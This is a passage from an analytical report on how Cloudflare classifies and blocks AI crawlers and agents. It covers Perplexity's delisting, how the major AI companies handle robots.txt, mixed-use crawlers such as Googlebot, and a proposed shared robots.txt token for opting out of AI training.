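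Cloudflare's directory is better evidence. In June 2026 it had a page for Perplexity-User under AI Assistant. Lee had said the year before that the directory listed verified bots and signed agents (a class of user-directed software explained below), so the page suggests that Cloudflare had readmitted Perplexity-User. The page also has an entry in the field for a Web Bot Auth key directory, but the file listed there has the kind of name that OpenAI gives its IP lists, so the entry is weak evidence that Perplexity signs its requests.

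TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler List Q3 2026* (2026), by contrast, reports that both PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User were absent from the directory. The company, which catalogues the technology that websites use, checked the directory's AI bots in August and again on 1 October. It could have missed an entry, because it looked for user agents and 28 of the 95 AI bots in the directory had none listed. It also reported OAI-SearchBot as absent, although Cloudflare names that bot as its example of an AI Search bot.

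PerplexityBot is therefore probably still off the list. It is unclear whether Perplexity-User is back on it, and the example in the July documentation is more likely a leftover than a sign that Cloudflare has relisted it. TechnologyChecker quotes Perplexity's documentation as saying that Perplexity-User "generally ignores robots.txt rules", and obeying those rules is one of Cloudflare's two tests for Verified bots. If Cloudflare has relisted Perplexity-User, it has overlooked Perplexity's published statement that the agent doesn't meet this test.

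A firewall rule that admits the AI Assistant category lets in Perplexity-User only if Cloudflare currently verifies that bot. Site owners can check their firewall log to see whether the rule is letting it in.

### robots.txt and the other assistants

OpenAI has since moved towards Perplexity's position. In August 2025, Corral and colleagues held OpenAI up as the example of how to behave. When Cloudflare ran its comparison, OpenAI's documentation applied robots.txt to all three of its main bots. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI narrowed this to OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot. For ChatGPT-User, the documentation now says that because a user initiates the action, "robots.txt rules may not apply".

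"May not" leaves room for ChatGPT-User to comply some of the time, but the available data suggest that it often doesn't. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, examined European sites that had named ChatGPT-User in a disallow rule. In the first half of 2026, the bot reached disallowed pages on nearly half of them, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator's stated policy, so its figures measure how often the bot went against site owners' rules, including when OpenAI hadn't promised to follow them.

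Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes the opposite view and says its bots honour robots.txt. It lists three bots: ClaudeBot for training, Claude-SearchBot for search and Claude-User for users' questions. If a site disallows Claude-User, Claude can't retrieve the site's pages to answer a question. The company also says its bots won't try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out software.

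This commitment predates the February 2026 update that drew attention to it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs* (2026) dates the update to 20 February and describes new text on what each bot does and the effects of blocking it. But Anthropic's help page already included the general promise in August 2025, and Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found Anthropic advertising all three bots that month. The promise covers only crawlers and fetchers. Anthropic deals separately with Claude-Agent, the browsers it hosts so that Claude can carry out tasks on websites.

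Cloudflare's rule has no exception for fetches made on a user's behalf. Read literally, it should disqualify ChatGPT-User from its label, yet TechnologyChecker found the bot in the directory in October 2026, and Lee and Becker use it as their standard example of an Agent. One reason may be that Cloudflare has seldom checked. By TechnologyChecker's count in August, Cloudflare had confirmed robots.txt compliance for 10 of the 87 AI bots then in the directory. The other 77 include bots whose operators promise to comply, such as ClaudeBot, so the figure measures how much Cloudflare had confirmed, not how many bots misbehave. The continuous checks that Cloudflare announced in October 2026 should make it harder to avoid deciding whether bots like ChatGPT-User can keep the label.

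Still, there are grounds for treating OpenAI and Perplexity differently. ChatGPT-User identifies itself, so sites can block it at the firewall, and in Cloudflare's test it stopped making requests once blocked. In practice, Cloudflare seems to require bots to identify themselves honestly but to enforce robots.txt less strictly when a bot is fetching a page for a user. That policy may be sensible, but it differs from Cloudflare's documentation.

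### Signed agents and the strangers behind them

ChatGPT-User fetches pages, but newer agents operate a whole browser, clicking, filling in forms and placing orders. They fit poorly into Cloudflare's program, which was designed for bots whose operators decided where they went. Later in August 2025, Lee introduced a separate class called "signed agents". To qualify, an agent had to take its directions generally from end users rather than a single company, its platform had to sign each request with Web Bot Auth, and it had to comply with a signed-agent policy. The first four were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block.

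Lee illustrated the boundary with two of Cloudflare's own products. Browser Rendering runs browsers in the cloud for customers, and it could not be a Verified bot because those customers chose the pages. URL Scanner uses Browser Rendering to inspect links, but it could be a Verified bot because the Cloudflare team behind it directed the traffic and signed it with its own key.

On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare merged the classes. Signed agents became Verified, and the distinction between Direct and Intermediary access replaced the old one. URL Scanner is now Verified and Direct, according to its directory page from Cloudflare. The cloud browser service, now called Browser Run, is Verified and Intermediary, as Cloudflare lists it, so a product that couldn't qualify in 2025 has the label with no change in who steers it. (Its function for crawling has a separate identity.)

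The label means less for an intermediary such as Browserbase. Cloudflare can establish that a request came from Browserbase's machines, but the site owner would also like to know who Browserbase made it for, and the signature doesn't identify them. If Browserbase had signed all its requests in the summer of 2025, Cloudflare could have separated them from requests by Perplexity's own machines, but it couldn't have picked out the 45,000 that Browserbase made for Perplexity from the millions it made for everyone else.

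A site may trust a platform without trusting everyone who uses it, a problem Cloudflare calls transitive trust. This also makes removing a platform an imprecise penalty. If one of a platform's 5,000 customers copied a newspaper's archive, delisting the platform would cut off the other 4,999 as well. Leaving it listed would let the offender keep sending requests under a trusted name.

Cloudflare is experimenting with a remedy that uses Forwarded, an existing header that lets an intermediary disclose whom it is acting for. Lee and Becker give an example header that identifies OpenAI as the party behind a request and includes OpenAI's stated use of the content. A site owner who allows or refuses OpenAI could then apply that choice even when the request arrives through another company's platform.

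The scheme still depends on the intermediary telling the truth, and there can be more than one intermediary. In an example from Laxman, a person types a question into one company's app, which passes it to another company's assistant, which fetches the page. A header that names the app does not identify the person to the site owner. Naming the person would create a privacy problem, and Lee and Becker concede that the system may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

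### The gatekeeper objection

In its reply, Perplexity called Cloudflare a "would-be gatekeeper" and warned of a "two-tiered internet" in which people's access depends on whether an infrastructure company has approved their tools. It also suggested that Cloudflare had wanted "a clever publicity moment" and had picked a customer to provide it. The search journalist Roger Montti thought Perplexity made a strong case that Cloudflare was blocking legitimate traffic. ArnoldIT's *Self-Appointed Gatekeepers and AI Wizards Clash* (2025) alluded to Cloudflare's role in its title but also mocked Perplexity for its impatience with anything that slows its traffic.

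Perplexity is an interested party, but the objection doesn't depend on its good faith. Cloudflare sells bot management, so it benefits from alarm about hidden crawlers. It also runs Pay Per Crawl, a marketplace where sites can charge crawlers for access, and cloud browsers to which it has given its own Verified label. These interests don't show that Cloudflare judged Perplexity unfairly, but they gave it reasons to want the result it reported, so it matters more that the method behind the 3–6 million figure is unpublished.

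Cloudflare's main answer is that it doesn't decide who can access a site. Laxman writes that this is "ultimately up to the individual site owner", and since July 2026 the Verified label alone has not been enough to give a bot access. The answer is fair for owners who choose their settings but weaker for the many who never change them, because their sites block new agents without the label by default, and an operator whose application fails can only ask Cloudflare again.

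Letting others keep lists too would be a more substantial answer. Cloudflare has proposed an open format for registries of bots' signing keys, and PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* describes how a site could import keys from several registries at once. Cloudflare also published a working demonstration for Caddy, a web server program anyone can run, so a site could check signatures without Cloudflare. A university or a publishers' association could keep a registry with its own standards. That would reduce Cloudflare's control over bot identity, but a registry of keys doesn't record how bots behave, which was what Cloudflare and Perplexity were arguing about.

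## Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot: crawlers that serve both search and training

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its verified bots program for hiding its crawlers' identity. Google, Apple and Microsoft identify their crawlers, but a site owner who recognises Googlebot still can't tell whether Google wants the page for its search index, for training a model, or both.

Cloudflare lets site owners allow or block search and training separately. This works for OpenAI, which uses OAI-SearchBot for search and GPTBot for training, but Googlebot makes a single request for both purposes. If the owner allows Search and blocks Training, the two settings conflict, so Cloudflare needs a further rule to decide which one applies. It announced three versions of that rule between July and September 2026.

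### Why Cloudflare objects to mixed-use crawlers

Lee and Becker call the owner's position a "Faustian bargain" because the owner must either let AI train on the site in order to appear in search, or refuse and risk that nobody finds it. On competition, they argue that a new AI company has to send a training crawler that sites can refuse without losing search traffic, while an established search company can collect the same text with a crawler that sites depend on. In their view, this tempts newcomers to be evasive.

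Few website owners feel able to block Googlebot, and Cloudflare's *Google’s AI advantage* reports that almost no website disallows it in full. According to Constantin (2026), in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*, Googlebot gives Google about twice the data access of rival AI companies. *Google’s AI advantage* also reports that Googlebot saw about 714 times as many unique URLs as Common Crawl's CCBot, but that ratio is a poor measure of Google's lead because Common Crawl is a small non-profit. Some of that lead would exist anyway, because Google had a very large search crawl before it had a chatbot.

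Cloudflare has a related complaint about AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer questions inside Google Search. It argues that publishers can't realistically block Googlebot, so they have to let Google use their pages in answers that send back little traffic. This use, called grounding, doesn't involve training, so a site owner who keeps pages out of training can still lose readers to AI answers.

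### The companies' alternative

Google's answer to the training complaint is Google-Extended, a name that site owners can use in robots.txt. No crawler sends it as a user agent. A site that wants to stay in Google Search but out of training writes:

```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

If a site blocks Google-Extended in its robots.txt file, Googlebot still fetches the site's pages, but Google commits not to use them to train its Gemini models or for grounding in Gemini. The rule doesn't cover AI Overviews, which Google treats as part of Search. Apple's equivalent for training is Applebot-Extended. Microsoft has relied on two tags, NoArchive and NoCache, that site owners put on individual pages.

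There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. The site's server sends each page once for both purposes instead of twice, and the owner can still refuse training with a token. A separate training crawler would add little protection, because an honest company would obey the token anyway and a dishonest one could train on the copies its search crawler had collected.

When a company uses a separate crawler for training, a site owner can check the server logs to see which pages it requested and can block it with a firewall. The owner can do neither with Google-Extended, because Google applies that setting inside its own systems after the page has left the site.

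### July: the strictest setting wins

On 1 July 2026 Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September Cloudflare would treat mixed-use crawlers, including Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot, according to the most restrictive setting that matched any of their behaviours. A site that blocked Training would therefore block all three, even if its owner had only switched on the older "Block AI bots" option and never considered search. Owners could opt out beforehand.

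The plan also applied to new customers, for whom Cloudflare intended to block Training and Agent bots by default on pages with ads and leave Search open. Under the strictest-setting rule, the Training block would also have blocked Googlebot on those pages, despite the open Search setting. MITSMR Middle East's *Cloudflare Puts Publishers in Control With Default Block on AI Web Crawlers* described the plan as a default block on mixed-use crawlers at ad-supported sites.

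Cloudflare hoped the new defaults would push companies to split their crawlers, according to *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* (Campbell, 2026). This was risky because Cloudflare's own customers would have started to disappear from Google's results if Google had done nothing by the deadline.

### August: four conditions

Cloudflare softened the plan on 21 August. Lee, in *Say it once*, introduced a Disallow option for Training and offered mixed-use crawlers a way to stay on sites that chose it. The operator has to meet four conditions:

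- The bot respects a no-training preference in robots.txt, by whatever mechanism.
- Site owners can opt out of AI summaries.
- Owners can see which of their URLs the operator made available for training, along with metrics on search results.
- The operator can show publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's traditional search results.

Lee called transparency "the price of admission". Cloudflare would still block any crawler whose operator didn't provide it.

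The same post announced Bot Preference Sync, which writes a site's robots.txt from the settings in its Cloudflare dashboard. Until then, a site could disallow a crawler in robots.txt while its firewall let the crawler in. Lee writes that some crawlers treat such a mismatch as grounds for ignoring the preference or trying to get around the block. The feature adds its rules above the file's existing contents and updates the list of bots from BotBase, Cloudflare's database. It works only on whole categories, so a publisher that has licensed its articles to one AI company and wants an exception for that company's crawler has to turn the feature off and edit the file by hand.

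Lee's sample file disallows three training bots and "MixedUseBot-Extended", a placeholder that follows the pattern of Google-Extended. A site owner who disallowed Googlebot itself would also be asking Google to stop crawling for search.

### September: Disallow and Block part ways

On 15 September Becker announced the current rule in Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026), which presents it as a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Cloudflare now labels those companies' crawlers Accountable. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, sets out the four Training settings:

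- **Allow** admits every training crawler unless another rule stops it.
- **Disallow AI Training** publishes the preference in robots.txt, admits Accountable crawlers for search and blocks all other training crawlers.
- **Block on pages with ads** stops training crawlers, including mixed-use ones, on pages where Cloudflare detects an ad.
- **Block** stops them all across the whole domain.

When a site allows Search and refuses Training, Cloudflare's treatment of Googlebot has depended on the date and the setting, while its treatment of GPTBot has hardly varied.

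| Rule | Googlebot | GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| Block, before 15 September | Admitted, because Block did not yet cover mixed-use crawlers | Blocked |
| Block, as planned in July | Blocked | Blocked |
| Disallow, as announced on 21 August | Admitted if Google met the four conditions | Blocked |
| Disallow, since 15 September | Admitted for search as Accountable | Blocked |
| Block on pages with ads, since 15 September | Blocked on those pages only | Blocked on those pages only |
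| Block, since 15 September | Blocked everywhere | Blocked everywhere |

If the newspaper chooses Disallow today, Cloudflare refuses GPTBot's request for an article. When Googlebot requests the same article, Cloudflare recognises it as an Accountable crawler, confirms that the site allows Search and passes the request on. Google receives the full text, and the newspaper uses a line in robots.txt to ask Google not to train on it.

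The July plan for Googlebot survives only as a choice. An owner who picks Block now really does leave Google, Bing and Apple's search.

### Existing blocks and new domains

Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites blocked AI training, while under 1% blocked search. Because Block now also stops crawlers that serve both purposes, Cloudflare converted existing Training blocks to the new robots.txt rule, which kept those sites in search. Owners who want to block Googlebot have to select Block again.

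The gap between the two figures supports Lee and Becker's account of the bargain, because many owners object to training but hardly any would give up search to prevent it. Even blocking only AI crawlers may reduce a site's traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School that found news publishers lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers in robots.txt.

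The defaults for new domains are less clear, because Cloudflare left contradictory statements online. Its changelog entry of 1 July (Cloudflare, 2026) gives the original plan, which blocks Training and Agent bots on pages with ads. Lee's August post replaced that plan. New customers who tick "I monetize from pages with ads on this domain" start with Training set to Disallow, and all others start with no blocks. Lee mentions no default block on Agent bots for either group. PPC Land's article on the August post reports both versions and lists the July defaults as still due on 15 September.

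The August defaults are very probably the ones in force. Cloudflare stated them later and more specifically, and the July default would have put new ad-funded sites in the position that the September change was meant to avoid. Rijo found that in late September, Cloudflare's documentation of the blocking controls still had the July wording, which listed three options and said that every Training block also stops mixed-use crawlers. That is true of both current Block settings, but the page didn't mention Disallow.

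### How far the three companies meet the conditions

Set against the August conditions, the three Accountable companies have a patchy record.

| Condition | Google | Apple | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respects a no-training rule in robots.txt | Yes, Google-Extended | Yes, Applebot-Extended | From 1 February 2027 |
| Offers an opt-out from AI summaries | Yes, for a whole domain | Unclear | Page tags now; a new preference from February 2027 |
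| Reports which URLs it made available for training | No | No | No |
| Shows that refusing training doesn't hurt search | States it | States it | States it |

Microsoft does not yet meet the most basic condition. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, reported on the day of the launch that Google and Apple honour training opt-outs and that Bing's support for the robots.txt rule was pending. For the four and a half months from September to February, a site that chooses Disallow therefore lets Bingbot in and publishes a rule that Microsoft doesn't yet read. Until Microsoft supports the rule, the site's owner can opt out of training by adding Microsoft's older tags to each page.

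No company has met the reporting condition. PPC Land found in August that no major operator offered URL-level reports on training, and none appears to have introduced them since. Such reports would do more than the other conditions to make up for the lack of separate crawlers, because they would give site owners some of the evidence that a training crawler leaves in their logs.

The companies say that opting out of training does not affect a site's search ranking. Lee asked for a demonstration. A convincing one might compare the rankings of similar sites before and after some of them opted out.

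Cloudflare still gave all three crawlers the Accountable label, so it seems to have accepted commitments and partial controls in place of full compliance. That may have been the only way to keep Bing on the 17% of sites that refuse training, but it makes the label weaker than the August post led site owners to expect.

### The British requirement on Google

Google's opt-out from AI summaries is partly a response to a regulator. In February 2026 a Google executive said that letting sites opt out without losing search visibility would be a major engineering project. Google began testing such a control on 3 June, the day the UK's Competition and Markets Authority imposed its first binding conduct requirement on how Google treats publishers. According to PPC Land, the main obligations take legal force on 3 December 2026, and those covering controls over individual pages follow on 3 March 2027.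 *Google Updates Control What You Share With Google Search Doc* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that by 21 October Google had added the control to its help page on what sites share with Search.

*Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) pointed out in June that site owners lacked the click data they needed to use the opt-out sensibly. A publisher can't estimate what it would lose by opting out without knowing how many readers arrive through AI answers. Cloudflare wanted the regulator to go further and make Google split its crawler.

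### What Disallow leaves to trust

Cloudflare's network, which Becker presents as the remedy for the limits of robots.txt, does work as one for GPTBot because it can block that crawler. But as Rijo observes, it still sends pages to the Accountable crawlers, and site owners have to rely on the operators to keep their word about how they use the content.

Cloudflare's monitoring can't verify that Google keeps its promise. The checks Cloudflare announced in October test whether bots fetch pages that robots.txt disallows for them. A Google-Extended rule doesn't block Googlebot from any pages, so Google could break the promise without triggering these checks.

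The rule also fits poorly with what Cloudflare asked for in July. OpenAI and Anthropic run separate crawlers for training, as Lee and Becker had urged, and Cloudflare blocks those crawlers at its network. Google, Apple and Microsoft kept theirs combined and still receive the pages. The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because OpenAI also gets the text through OAI-SearchBot if the site allows Search. Even so, the September rule gives companies little reason to split their crawlers.

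### A shared no-training token

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single robots.txt entry for refusing training. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the proposal, and Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, quotes its example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This refuses training for the whole site except the press kit. The entry looks like a crawler's name but specifies a use, so one rule can address every participating company. In *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, Sasson (2026) warns that no existing rule counts as this preference, not even one that uses an asterisk to cover all user agents. Cloudflare's customers can add the entry by hand because Bot Preference Sync keeps what is already in the file.

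| Company | Start date | Difference in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Adds a separate preference for grounding |
| Google | Early 2027 | Treats the entry as a Google-Extended block, so it also covers grounding in Gemini |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Keeps its existing crawler controls as well |
| Anthropic | Work has started; no date | None announced |

Microsoft will retire NoArchive and NoCache as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027, according to Rijo and Sasson. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, gives 1 February, probably confusing it with the date the new preferences start. Apple is not among the four firms backing the opt-out token, although its crawler is Accountable, and Meta has made no commitment.

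The proposal is an individual draft that expires on 3 May 2027, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has not approved it. The task force's own group on AI preferences has worked for nearly two years, and its *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, eds., 2026) was also still a draft in September. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, told reporters that adopting a text before the review had finished was "the antithesis" of the standards process. He also objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless a site opts out.

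Abu-Fadel cites data from ScalePost, a company that tracks AI crawlers, on roughly a billion requests that the four companies' crawlers made to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days. Only 0.15% of the requests, or about 1.5 million, were for robots.txt. This is weaker evidence that the crawlers neglect the file than it seems, because a crawler can read it once and then fetch thousands of pages under the same rules.

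Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for publishers, calls the token "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to stop buying text from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl's copies.
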